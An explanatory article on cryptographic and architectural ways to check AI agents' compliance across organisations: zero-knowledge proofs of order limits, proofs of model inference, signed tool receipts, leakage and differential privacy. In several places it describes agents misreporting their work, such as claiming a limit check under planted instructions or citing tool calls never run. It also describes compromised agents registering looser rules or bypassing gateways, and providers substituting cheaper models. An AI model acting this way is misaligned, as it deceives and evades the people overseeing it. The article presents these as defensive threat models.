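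A live exchange is inconvenient for an audit, so provers usually calculate the challenge themselves as a hash of the statement and the messages so far. They can't control the hash to get a challenge that suits them. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

### A $7.35 million order under a $10 million cap

In Gopalakrishna's main example, a trading firm's agent prepares an order worth $7.35 million for a client. Before the order goes out, a risk agent must confirm that it doesn't exceed the client's $10 million cap. The risk agent doesn't need access to the amount.

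The trading agent's software first makes a commitment, a value that fixes a hidden number so that nobody can change it later:

C = vG + rH

Here v is the amount in cents, r is a random number, and G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. Such points have their own rules of addition, and vG means v copies of G added together. Because r is random, C is equally likely to be any point on the curve, so nobody could work out v from C, even with unlimited computing power. To open C as a different amount, the prover would need to know how many copies of G add up to H, which nobody knows.

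The verifier knows only the cap and C. It subtracts one from the other:

cap·G − C = cap·G − (vG + rH) = (cap − v)G − rH

The result has the same form as the original commitment, with cap − v as the hidden number and −r as the random one. The verifier therefore has a commitment to the unused part of the limit, $2.65 million, but has not learned that figure or the size of the order.

The prover still has to show that the hidden difference isn't negative. Numbers wrap around here, as they do in secret sharing, so a negative number appears as a very large positive one. A range proof shows that the difference fits into 32 binary digits, so it lies between zero and about $43 million. An order of $12.5 million would leave −$2.5 million, which wraps around to a number far too long to fit. The prover gives a second range proof for v itself, because otherwise a "negative" order would pass.

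The simplest kind of range proof commits to each binary digit separately and proves that it is 0 or 1 without revealing which. The verifier then multiplies the digit commitments by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and checks that they add up to the commitment for the whole number. A newer method called Bulletproofs compresses the proof, so doubling the number of digits adds only 64 bytes to it.

Gopalakrishna measured both methods on a single processor core:

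| Binary digits | Bulletproofs: size | Time to prove | Time to verify | Digit by digit: size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.4 ms | 7.1 KB | 191 ms | 194 ms |
| 32 | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |
| 64 | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms | 56.5 KB | 1,450 ms | 1,500 ms |

The digit-by-digit version is written in Python and the Bulletproofs version in Rust, a much faster language, so comparing their sizes is fairer than comparing their times.

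The paper reports a 608-byte proof that takes 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to verify, but those figures are for one range statement, and the order check needs two. Doubling the times gives about 12 milliseconds to prove and 2 to verify. By the paper's size formula, a single combined proof would take 672 bytes. Gopalakrishna timed the full sequence, from looking up the rule to writing the log entry, only with the slower method, and estimated it for Bulletproofs. Even if that estimate is somewhat low, the check should take well under the 106 milliseconds that Distributed Sentinel needs per action.

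Combining proofs saves more space as their number grows. Proofs for sixteen 64-digit statements take 928 bytes when combined and 10,752 bytes when separate. Combining them also cuts the verifier's time by about half. The prover needs 173 milliseconds, which suits a periodic report better than a live order.

### Tying a proof to one request

Without further protection, an agent could prove that a small order is within the cap and then attach the same proof to a large one. Gopalakrishna's system prevents this with a gateway, a small program that issues a fresh random number for each request and later verifies the proof. To produce the challenge, the prover must hash that number together with the order's reference, the version of the rule and the identities of both agents. If any of these changes, the challenge changes too, and the old answers fail verification.

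The gateway contains no language model, so no prompt can make it accept an invalid proof. An attacker who plants instructions in the trading agent's data might get the agent to write "I checked, it's under the limit", but could not make it produce a valid proof of a false statement.

A compromised agent might instead register a rule with a cap of $20 million and truthfully prove that it obeys that rule. To stop this, a governance team signs every rule, and the gateway checks the signature each time it reads a rule. The gateway also refuses any order without a proof. This helps only if agents have no other way to place an order.

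The system behaved as intended in all eleven adversarial tests. The prover's software did not produce a proof for an order over the cap. The verifier rejected altered proofs and proofs made for another request or an older version of the rule. The system also rejected rules without the right signature and detected an edited log entry. In one test, 2,000 random forgery attempts failed, but that is a tiny fraction of the possible forgeries. Gopalakrishna says that such a test can find mistakes in the software, but that the evidence for soundness is mathematical.

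Another 19 checks passed when run over the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. Neither standard has a place for a proof, so Gopalakrishna added one. Companies that wanted to exchange such proofs would first have to agree on a format.

### Which rules fit

Rules based on limits or lists suit this kind of proof well. For example, to show that a client is on an approved list, a prover can show that the committed client number equals one of the entries without revealing which. It can also join such statements with "and" and "or", as in "the order is under $10 million and the client is on the list". Gopalakrishna has published timings only for limits, and leaves measurements of lists and combinations for later.

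Commitments of this kind can also be added together. The purchasing agent made three $90 purchases, so the sum of the three commitments is a commitment to $270, and no valid proof can show that this total is under the $250 daily limit. This works when one company made all three purchases, but if three companies made one each, none of them knows all the numbers it would need for the proof.

A company can't prove in this way that a message is suitable for the client, because nobody has a formula for suitability. It could prove that it kept only part of the Titan rule. It could show that the project number attached to an email is not on a list of secret projects, but not that the message "Improved login security" gives nothing away. Gopalakrishna's system can record what a language model decided about such a message and what the model had read, but it doesn't prove that the decision was right.

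### Proving that a language model ran correctly

A different kind of proof shows that a particular language model produced a given output. A supplier could commit to the weights of an agreed judge model, run it on a confidential message, and prove that this model produced the verdict "suitable". The checker would not have to trust the supplier to run the right model, but the verdict could still be wrong.

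Such proofs take far more work. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens of text. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare it with newer systems:

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 0.39 seconds |
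| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | CPU server | 0.34 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | CPU server | 0.70 seconds |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.30 seconds |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 0.019 seconds |

The rows describe different tasks. zkLLM's figure is for reading an existing text, while DeepProve and zkAgent prove a whole sequence that the model has generated. DeepProve was tested on two servers, and the table shows the better results.

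The last row is from Attestable, a start-up that reported in August 2026 that it could prove 53 tokens per second for a model more than twice the size of zkLLM's. At that rate, a 16,000-token case file would take about five minutes. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the system handles at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 can read, and rounds the numbers in the model's matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. Verification takes 157 to 648 milliseconds. Attestable calls these alpha results and expects to improve on them. However, it hasn't named its proof system, which a checker would need to know in order to rely on mathematics instead of trust.

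AI developers are working on this too. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a system that would let users confirm that an answer came from the model they asked for, and not from a cheaper one that a routing service had substituted. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

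For most systems, generating a proof still takes hundreds or thousands of times as long as running the model. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, ran a 2025 system called zkGPT on a machine with 192 cores. GPT-2 took 95 milliseconds to respond, and the proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 249 to 341 times for zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model.

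Published times also depend heavily on the set-up. Xia and colleagues measured one layer and estimated that zkLLM would need 25.5 minutes for the whole 7-billion-parameter model. Another team timed zkLLM at about 6.5 minutes on a model of that size.

### Where the proving time goes

Verifying a proof takes much less computation than producing one, largely because of a technique called sumcheck, which many of these systems use for matrix multiplication. Suppose a prover claims that 2, 3, 5 and 10 add up to 20. The formula h(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + 4xy gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

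1. The prover adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 5 + 10x. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value, x = 7, which gives 75. The prover sends h(7, y) = 23 + 29y, and the verifier checks that 23 + 52 = 75.
3. The verifier picks another random value, y = 3, which gives 110. It then checks that h(7, 3) really is 110.

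A prover who claimed a total of 21 would have to send a wrong formula at some point, and two different formulas rarely agree at a value picked at random from a large range. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. The verifier does a few small calculations in each round, but the prover has to work through all billion terms.

Language models make this harder. They normally use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, for which GPUs have special circuits, but many proof systems need 256-bit numbers. The prover has to account for every intermediate value, not just the answer. Steps such as softmax don't reduce neatly to sums, so the prover looks up each result in a table and proves that the entry is there. The prover also has to commit to all this data and later open parts of the commitments for checking.

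Xia and colleagues found that none of these steps always takes the most time. In zkLLM, opening commitments took the largest share of the time (36%) with 1,024 tokens of text, but recalculating the intermediate values took the largest share (44%) with 2,048 tokens. In a related system that proves training steps, opening the commitments to a 7-billion-parameter model's fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whatever the length of the text. Opening the commitments to the intermediate values took 6 seconds with 64 tokens and 55 seconds with 2,048.

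A proof can need too much memory to run at all. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT needed 240 GB of memory for 64 tokens and 532 GB for 256. Using more than 16 processor threads didn't speed it up, because the threads were waiting for data from memory. Their system, zkComposer, splits the proof into parts that each cover a few layers of the model or a stretch of the text. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so a prover can't swap in different ones. Proving the parts at the same time was up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT, and proving them one after another used up to 8.1 times less memory.

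A valid proof may also establish less than a checker expects. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider chooses weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one. The model has the promised design and number of parameters, and the proof is valid, but the calculation is trivial. A checker therefore needs evidence about the quality of the weights the provider committed to, such as the results of an earlier audit.

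### Checking a random path through the model

The prover can avoid much of this overhead if the verifier accepts a spot check. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover runs the model normally and commits to the value of every neuron. The verifier then picks a random path from the output back to the input. For each neuron on the path, the prover reveals its value, weights and inputs, and the verifier recalculates the value from the weights and inputs.

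The test follows a whole path because checking single neurons gives poor evidence. Two models often behave almost identically in their early layers, so a check on a random neuron there would probably pass even if the supplier had used the wrong model.

On Llama-2-7B and one consumer GPU, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Verification took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the proof was larger, at 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB.

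In exchange, the guarantee becomes statistical. It assumes that two models with clearly different outputs also differ along almost any internal path. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and on two versions of Llama-2-7B, one of them trained further for chat. They found measurable differences on every path they tried, though the language model test used only 25 short texts. They also tried to forge internal values to fit the wrong answer, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing.

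A supplier might escape detection by making a very small change to the model. If it alters a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting that neuron, and the verifier would need to check about 2,800 paths for an even chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. They recommend the method for repeated audits and for suppliers who face penalties, since a supplier who routinely substitutes a cheaper model will probably get caught eventually.

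A more basic problem for confidential records is that the method isn't zero-knowledge. The verifier sees some of the model's weights and internal values, and has to know the input at the end of the path. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping the path check in a zero-knowledge proof, which should still take much less computation than proving the whole model, but they haven't built this.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

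Often the question is whether an agent did what it reports. An agent might claim to have searched a mailbox and found three emails from Alice when it never ran the search. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, points out that a proof of inference wouldn't catch this, because a model can run correctly and still output a false statement.

In Basu's system, NabaOS, the language model requests a tool call but separate software carries it out. That software writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, and key facts such as the number of results. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. A checking program then compares each claim in the model's answer with the receipts. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the answer.

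Basu tested this on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The six types of error were equally common, so their detection rates should also average 91%, but they average 87%, ranging from 78% for invented sources to 94% for invented tool calls.

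Receipts don't help if the tool returns false data or if somebody steals the key. They also protect users against an unreliable model more than they protect outsiders against a dishonest company, because the company's software holds the key and the company could sign receipts for calls that never happened. Giving the key to an outside checker wouldn't solve this, since anyone who can verify this type of signature can also forge it. The checker would also have to read the facts in the receipts, which may be confidential.

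Basu objects to zero-knowledge proofs because they take minutes per query and need special hardware. That is fair for most proofs of inference, but not for the order-limit proof, which takes about as long as checking a receipt and keeps the amount hidden.

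## What leaks even when the methods work as designed?

The order-limit proof hides the size of an order, but the risk agent still learns that the order is within the cap. Any check gives somebody an answer, and that answer reveals something about the records behind it. The party that answers also learns something from the question, and anyone watching the network can see when the two sides communicate and how much data they send. This happens even if the enclave is intact and no more parties collude than the protocol allows.

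### What marketing learns from a refusal

When R&D's sidecar returns "False" and the Titan email doesn't go out, marketing learns that Titan is sensitive. Wu and Gong say that marketing's agent never learns why. But their system also keeps an audit trail, with entries such as "blocked because entity X from department Y has constraint Z". Participants in the user study rated these explanations 4.3 out of 5 for clarity. Anyone in marketing who could read the entries would know that R&D has a project under a non-disclosure agreement. The explanations help staff correct mistakes but can also reveal confidential information, so the company has to decide who may see them.

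Wu and Gong prove that one reply itself reveals at most 1 bit, and k replies at most k bits. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

These limits are averages, and a rare answer can reveal more. Suppose R&D restricts 1% of its records. Marketing could guess "True" every time and be right for 99% of records, so a reply reveals only 0.08 bits on average. But a "False" reveals that the record is in the restricted 1%, which is about 6.6 bits. The number of bits also doesn't measure how damaging the information is, since a one-bit answer can reveal whether the company is planning layoffs.

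The departments can leak less in total by using a count instead of separate answers. In Wu and Gong's version, both sidecars work from an agreed list of record identifiers. Marketing's sidecar encrypts a 1 for each record it is asking about and a 0 for the others. R&D's sidecar adds up the entries for records under a non-disclosure agreement without decrypting them, and marketing's sidecar decrypts the sum. A count over k records can be any whole number from 0 to k, so it reveals at most log₂(k + 1) bits.

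Suppose an email draws on 20 records. Separate yes-or-no answers for each record can form 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million, so they reveal up to 20 bits. A count of the yes answers has only 21 possible values, so it reveals at most 4.4 bits. However, a count of 0 or 20 still reveals the status of every record.

Deciding to block requires less information than either, since one restricted record is enough. Wu and Gong's algorithm checks the records one at a time and stops at the first "False". But they also say that the sidecars send their queries in parallel to save time, in which case marketing's sidecar receives all 20 answers even if it doesn't need them.

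### Answers add up

Wu and Gong's analysis mainly covers single queries. They acknowledge that a malicious sidecar could learn about the structure of another department's records by combining the answers to many queries. They leave defences, such as limiting the number of queries, to future work.

Answers that each look harmless can reveal secrets when combined. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and regularly receives a count of the employees in treatment for cancer. The count includes no names, but if it rises on the day a new employee joins, the employer can guess that the new employee is in treatment.

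A protocol with a security proof can still leak confidential information through the answers it is designed to give. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) presents a protocol in which a client queries two servers and learns whether a result passes a threshold. The proof shows that the protocol reveals nothing beyond these answers, even when the client chooses queries based on earlier answers. But a client that makes 100 queries still learns whether each of the 100 results passes the threshold.

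One defence is to refuse any question whose answer would reveal too much, but the refusal can also reveal information. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* gives the example of a 24-year-old who wants a website to be less than 15% certain of their age. Suppose the user's software refuses a question only when the true answer would raise the website's certainty above 15%. The website can then work out which ages would have led to a refusal, and there may be only one. The software can prevent this by testing the limit for every possible age, so that its decision to refuse doesn't depend on the real one.

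*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) develops a similar idea called simulatable auditing, in which the asker could have predicted each refusal from the earlier questions and answers, and so learns nothing new from it. The drawback is that the software also refuses some questions it could safely have answered.

A missing proof can also reveal information. In Gopalakrishna's system, an honest prover produces no proof for an order over the cap, so the risk agent can infer the breach when no proof arrives. A prover that has crashed sends no proof either, so a missing proof is less certain evidence of a breach than a proof is of compliance.

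### Does zero-knowledge mode hide the answer?

Wu and Gong recommend zero-knowledge proofs for highly sensitive queries between organisations "where even boolean leakage is unacceptable", meaning that even a yes or no would reveal too much. This conflicts with their own theorem, under which the asker still learns the answer, though nothing else. The leakage limit is 1 bit, the same as for a plain query.

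The proof adds assurance that R&D's sidecar computed the answer correctly. It takes 45 milliseconds to generate and 2 to verify, while a plain query takes about 2 in total. The extra time may be worthwhile between companies, where one side could gain from a false answer. However, Wu and Gong's formal definition requires only that some set of records would give the stated answer. To provide that assurance, the proof would also have to refer to a commitment to R&D's actual records, which the definition doesn't mention.

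If a yes-or-no answer would reveal too much to one party, a designer can sometimes send it to another instead. In *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing*, servers compute the result of a query, but only the client sees it. This wouldn't help much with Titan, because marketing's staff would notice that their email had not gone out.

### Adding noise to the answers

The standard remedy for accumulated answers is differential privacy, which the simulated banks used when they trained a shared fraud detector. It can also protect the answers to questions if the party that answers adds random noise to them. Formally, a method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record, and any result y,

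P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) = y].

One record can raise the probability of a result by at most 11% at ε = 0.1, and can multiply it by up to 2.7 at ε = 1. Stronger protection requires more noise. For a simple count, the typical error (the standard deviation of the noise) is about 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1.

When a party answers several questions, the values of ε add up, so 20 answers at ε = 0.05 each have a total ε of 1. Steinke compares this total to a budget, because making one answer more accurate uses more of it and leaves less for the rest. If the total stays at 1, the typical error is 1.4 for a single count but 28 for each of 20 counts. Steinke proves that no better general rule exists under this definition. The noise can grow more slowly if the parties accept a tiny probability, δ, that the guarantee fails.

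Budgets also add up across organisations that hold data on the same people, even if the organisations don't coordinate. This helps where nobody oversees all of them, but it also means the total can keep growing without anyone tracking it.

Noise is a serious problem for a checker looking for one rare violation. Differential privacy hides whether any single record is present, which may be what the checker needs to know. According to course slides from OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project, the probability of detecting a record is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. The table shows this limit for a false-alarm rate of 1% and a negligible δ.

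| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4.5 | 90% |

To catch most single violations, the checker needs a large ε, which also means weak privacy for every other record. Improving the checker's software cannot remove this limit.

Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. The simplest way to add noise to them is to sometimes give the wrong answer, and at ε = 1, R&D's sidecar would have to do so about 27% of the time. Wu and Gong list noise as a possible defence against repeated queries, but a check that let through a quarter of the forbidden emails would be of little use.

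Noise distorts answers about large groups much less. Slides from a Boston University course contrast a noisy count of 826 ± 10 flu patients with a count of 3 ± 700 patients who have a brain tumour and a particular date of birth. The flu count is still informative, but the noise makes the other count useless. Companies could use differential privacy to monitor how often their agents reach a spending limit, but they would need another method to find the order that exceeded it.

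Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, but the US standards agency NIST says that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations assess the claims vendors may make, such as a promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the data. A company that receives such a claim from a partner should at least ask for the value of ε and how many answers it covers.

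### Who asks, when and how often

Encryption and proofs hide a message's contents but not its sender, timing or size. In Gopalakrishna's system, the gateway and anyone watching the network can see which rule an agent invoked, when, and how often. A burst of order-limit checks reveals that a firm is trading, even though the amounts stay hidden. For every check, the tamper-evident log also records both agents' identities, the rule and the result, so whoever holds the log has a lasting record of this activity.

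Gopalakrishna names some possible defences but doesn't test them. The parties could pad messages to a standard size or send them in batches to obscure their timing. They could also use private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch a database entry without the database's owner learning which one.

A query can reveal as much as its answer. When marketing's sidecar checks whether the Titan record permits an external audience, R&D learns that marketing is about to send outsiders something based on Titan. Wu and Gong set this aside because the querying sidecar already has that information. This may be harmless between departments, but a buyer that asks a supplier about a particular component might reveal its product plans. The count method offers some protection because marketing's sidecar encrypts its choice of records.

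### What the size of a message reveals

Systems that run a language model on hidden text have similar leaks. Das and colleagues point out that they can still reveal the length of the text, the number of texts in a batch and the volume of traffic. Some of the papers they reviewed include these leaks in their security analysis, some explicitly exclude them, and others don't mention them.

Measurements by Ma and colleagues show how closely traffic follows the length of the text. These are their figures for BERT-base:

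| Length of text | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 0.18 GB | 0.5 seconds |
| 64 tokens | 0.39 GB | 0.7 seconds |
| 128 tokens | 0.89 GB | 1.1 seconds |
| 256 tokens | 2.24 GB | 2.2 seconds |
| 512 tokens | 6.33 GB | 5.3 seconds |

Someone who knew which model was running could estimate the length of a hidden email from the traffic alone. Padding every text to 512 tokens would prevent this, but a 32-token message would then need 35 times as much data and take about 10 times as long.

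Some papers list what their methods leak in a "leakage function". They then prove that a program given only this list could imitate everything an observer sees, so nothing else leaks. Ma and colleagues' list includes the number and size of the comparisons in each operation. Without padding, these would depend on the secret random numbers that mask the data. Padding them to a fixed size raised the time for one operation from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds. The padding doesn't hide the length of the text, because a longer text needs more operations.

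Encrypted databases also leak information. In *FHE-SQL* (2025), the server can see the size of the database and the structure of each query, but not the values in the query. If someone searched for employees in one department with salaries above some figure, the server could still tell that the query was about pay.

The operator of a machine running an enclave can't read the encrypted data but can learn about it by watching which parts of memory the program uses. *ObliDB* (2017), a database that runs in an enclave, makes this pattern depend only on the sizes of the tables and the steps chosen to run the query. An optional padding mode replaces the true sizes with a public figure.

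Wu and Gong are less precise about their own system. They say they measure leakage in bits, but in their results they report each method's leakage only as "High" or "Low". If Distributed Sentinel made 1,000 queries a day, their theorem would allow up to 30,000 bits of leakage in a 30-day month. If R&D restricted only 1% of the records in question, the limit would be closer to 2,400 bits, since most of the answers would be easy to guess.

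## Which guarantees survive when no checker sees everything?

The parties learn whether an agent followed a rule, though the check may leak some of their data. A central checker with everyone's records could also compare the figures with the original documents, notice actions nobody submitted for checking, and trace a breach to its cause. Without such a checker, the parties need to know which of these things their method can still do.

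### Do separate checks catch what a central one would?

Wu and Gong prove that separate checks catch every violation that a check of the combined graphs would catch, on three assumptions:

- Every constraint that matters for security is in at least one department's graph.
- The rules are monotone, meaning that extra facts can never turn a "block" into an "allow".
- Every token reaches the sidecar that makes the decision.

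To prove this, suppose a check of the combined graph blocks an action. That graph must then contain a constraint that the action breaks. Some department's own graph contains the same constraint, so checking the action against that graph alone also blocks it. The deciding sidecar uses the token to find out which department to ask. This works for Titan because R&D's records contain the restriction, and marketing's question supplies the only other fact that matters, that the audience is external.

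The argument fails when the evidence is split. Suppose three departments share a $250 limit and every assumption holds: all three have recorded the limit, further purchases can never make a forbidden purchase acceptable, and every token arrives. Two departments have each spent $90, and the third now wants to spend $90. Even if every department adds the new purchase to its own records before checking, none of them counts more than $180, so they all allow it. The combined graph shows $270, a breach that the separate checks miss.

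Whether the theorem is true depends on what "constraint" means. If it means only the rule, the three departments are a counterexample. If it also includes the facts that break the rule, the theorem is true but covers only breaches that one department's records can establish. Wu and Gong leave to future work how to detect fields that are harmless separately but identify someone when combined.

The prototype nevertheless caught 95% of the benchmark's aggregation violations. This may be because its rule against dangerous combinations collects the categories of data from every step of a workflow and looks for forbidden pairs. That can work when the facts travel along one chain of messages, but three purchases in separate workflows would have no shared chain to check.

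*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest example of the underlying problem. One agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and only someone with both can gain a forbidden capability f, so the agents are safe separately but unsafe together. Security researchers have known about such combinations for decades, as Spera acknowledges. They also seem common in agents' work. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results together, though these steps weren't violations.

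Spera also derives a test for groups of agents. It uses a list of the smallest unsafe combinations of capabilities, and a group is unsafe exactly when its members' combined capabilities include one of them. The test is quick once the list exists, but it also needs the group's combined capabilities as input, which organisations that keep their records separate may be unwilling to supply.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether agents could notice dangerous combinations of information themselves, using 119 synthetic scenarios. In one, separate agents hold customers' names, their purchases and their insurance claims. An attacker who questions all of them can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

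Two of the models blocked only 31% and 39% of the sensitive questions when they just reasoned before answering. Asking agents to consider how the questioner might use an answer raised the rate to 89–97% across three models, but only 53–62% of the legitimate tasks succeeded. The best balance came from letting the agents share their histories of questions and answers and vote on whether to answer, with a single vote against being enough to refuse. This blocked 86–90% of the sensitive questions, and 66–70% of the legitimate tasks succeeded. The agents kept their data tables private, but they needed a shared record of who had asked what. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan, so their results are closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

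MPC and enclaves can handle split evidence because the computation covers every party's input. They can find the $270 total if the parties agreed on the rule beforehand and all take part.

A rule that spans several databases can sometimes be checked without joint computation. *Local verification of global integrity constraints in distributed databases* (1993) describes an algorithm that derives a test on local data. If a new entry passes the test and the rule held before, the rule still holds. For example, suppose agents may write only to customers on the legal department's approved list. If marketing's records already include a message to a customer, and all existing records comply, that customer must be on the list, so another message to them is allowed. For a new customer, marketing would have to ask the legal department.

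The theorem's other assumptions can fail too. Many rules have exceptions and so aren't monotone. If the legal department's graph contains a waiver that allows a public announcement of Titan, R&D's sidecar may still return "False" and block a permitted email. Unwritten rules cause the opposite error, in which a forbidden email is allowed. Wu and Gong acknowledge that their model excludes constraints found only in unstructured documents or people's heads. They attribute the remaining violations in their tests to the system matching text to the wrong records and so producing wrong tokens.

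Oversight that matches a central checker can still miss some harm. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider an agent that runs one program and then, if it finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires predicting whether the first program will finish, which no algorithm can do for all programs. If memory and running time are limited, the prediction is possible in principle but can take impractically long to compute. Checking one order against a cap is much easier because the checker needs only the amount, not a prediction of the agent's behaviour.

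### Whether the inputs are true

None of the four methods by itself ensures that its inputs are true. For example, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed amount is under the cap even if the firm's order system contains a different amount.

Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limit on such proofs than their speed. The paper compares its own system with five others. Four of them, including Distributed Sentinel, don't address the gap, and the fifth relies on a trusted recorder.

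One remedy is to run the prover beside the order database, so that the agent never handles the amount and the database can sign the commitment. If that is impractical, the database can give the agent the amount and a signature that ties it to the commitment. Both arrangements depend on an honest database owner, so they protect a firm from its own compromised agent better than they protect outsiders from the firm.

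To show an outsider which program produced the commitment, Gopalakrishna ties the proof to an enclave's attestation:

1. The gateway issues a random number for the request.
2. A program in the enclave reads the order amount and commits to it.
3. The enclave produces an attestation containing a hash of the commitment, the rule and its version, the random number and the order's reference.
4. The prover includes a hash of the attestation when it calculates the challenge for the proof.
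5. The gateway checks the attestation, the program's measurement and the proof together.

Nobody can reuse the attestation with a different commitment, or present the proof with a different attestation. The governance team also signs the measurement of the approved program, so the registry of rules specifies both the cap and the only program that may report on it.

This construction works in software but has not yet run on real enclave hardware. Gopalakrishna tested it with a mock authority, which stands in for the hardware's signing service and has a secret key that anyone can derive. The tests show that the gateway accepts a matching attestation and proof and rejects mismatches, but not that the system would resist someone who controls the machine.

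The next step is to run trials on Amazon's and Google's enclaves. Real attestations will be several kilobytes, compared with 608 bytes for the proof, and Gopalakrishna hasn't measured how long the gateway will take to validate them. Every rebuild of the program will also change its measurement, so the governance team will have to approve the program again. Partial adoption has already caused a failure in an early version. The prover always attached an attestation, but the gateway expected one only for rules with an approved program, so every proof for the other rules failed.

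Even real hardware wouldn't prove what data the program had read. A Nitro enclave has no network connection and receives data through its host machine, which may belong to the firm under scrutiny. Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection from the order database to the enclave, with the means of recognising the database built into the measured program. The host could then delay the data but couldn't read or change it. This part exists only as a specification. It would also require trust in hardware, which zero-knowledge proofs otherwise avoid, and it couldn't detect a false amount entered in the database.

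### Actions that avoid the check

A check on one channel doesn't cover actions taken through another. A trading agent might prove that one order is under the cap, then place a second by emailing a broker. The gateway would refuse an order without a proof, but the email bypasses it. Gopalakrishna isolated the prover from the rest of the network in a prototype and tested that isolation directly instead of relying on the configuration files.

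Wu and Gong note that Distributed Sentinel can fail if agents communicate without going through their sidecars, and suggest blocking such traffic at the network level. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) found that labels tracking where data came from worked within a single trusted system but failed after passing through a compromised relay. The paper's alternative uses signed labels and a separate record of the data's origins, but its guarantee holds only if every tool call goes through a trusted layer.

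A company can impose these controls on its own network, but it usually can't inspect a partner's. A supplier could send all its official agent's messages through the checker while an employee agrees prices some other way.

Similarly, a tamper-evident log reveals changes to its entries but not missing entries. Gopalakrishna warns that if each party verifies proofs for itself, a compromised party could verify a proof and act on it without logging it. A supplier could also prove that 99 orders comply and leave out the hundredth. To count the orders, the checker needs another source, such as the customers' own records.

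### A proof that a filter ran

Even if every message goes through the agreed check, the check can be wrong. Jin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the two guardrails in their attested system:

| Guardrail | Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe content | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Loki | False claims | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
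| Loki | True claims | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe content and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe content. Of the content it passed as safe, 13% was unsafe, and a user would have received it even after successfully verifying every attestation. These figures imply that a little under a quarter of the test set was unsafe, so the 13% would be lower in ordinary use if unsafe content were rarer there.

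Because of such errors, Jin and colleagues advise users to insist on open-source guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly. They expect most people to rely on the research community's judgement, because few will assess a guardrail from its code.

Running the same filter under MPC, or proving its output in zero knowledge, wouldn't make it more accurate. Numerical rules are less prone to error, because comparing an amount with a cap gives the right answer whenever the amount is true and the cap reflects the policy. Somebody still has to set and update the cap, and Gopalakrishna doesn't say who should.

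### Stopping after seeing the result

A protocol for joint computation is fair if, whenever one party learns the result, every party does. A protocol can be private and correct without being fair. In a two-party protocol, one side may have to send a last message before the other can learn the result. Cybernetica's *The Many Flavors of Multiparty Computation* points out that a dishonest party can skip this message and keep the result to itself.

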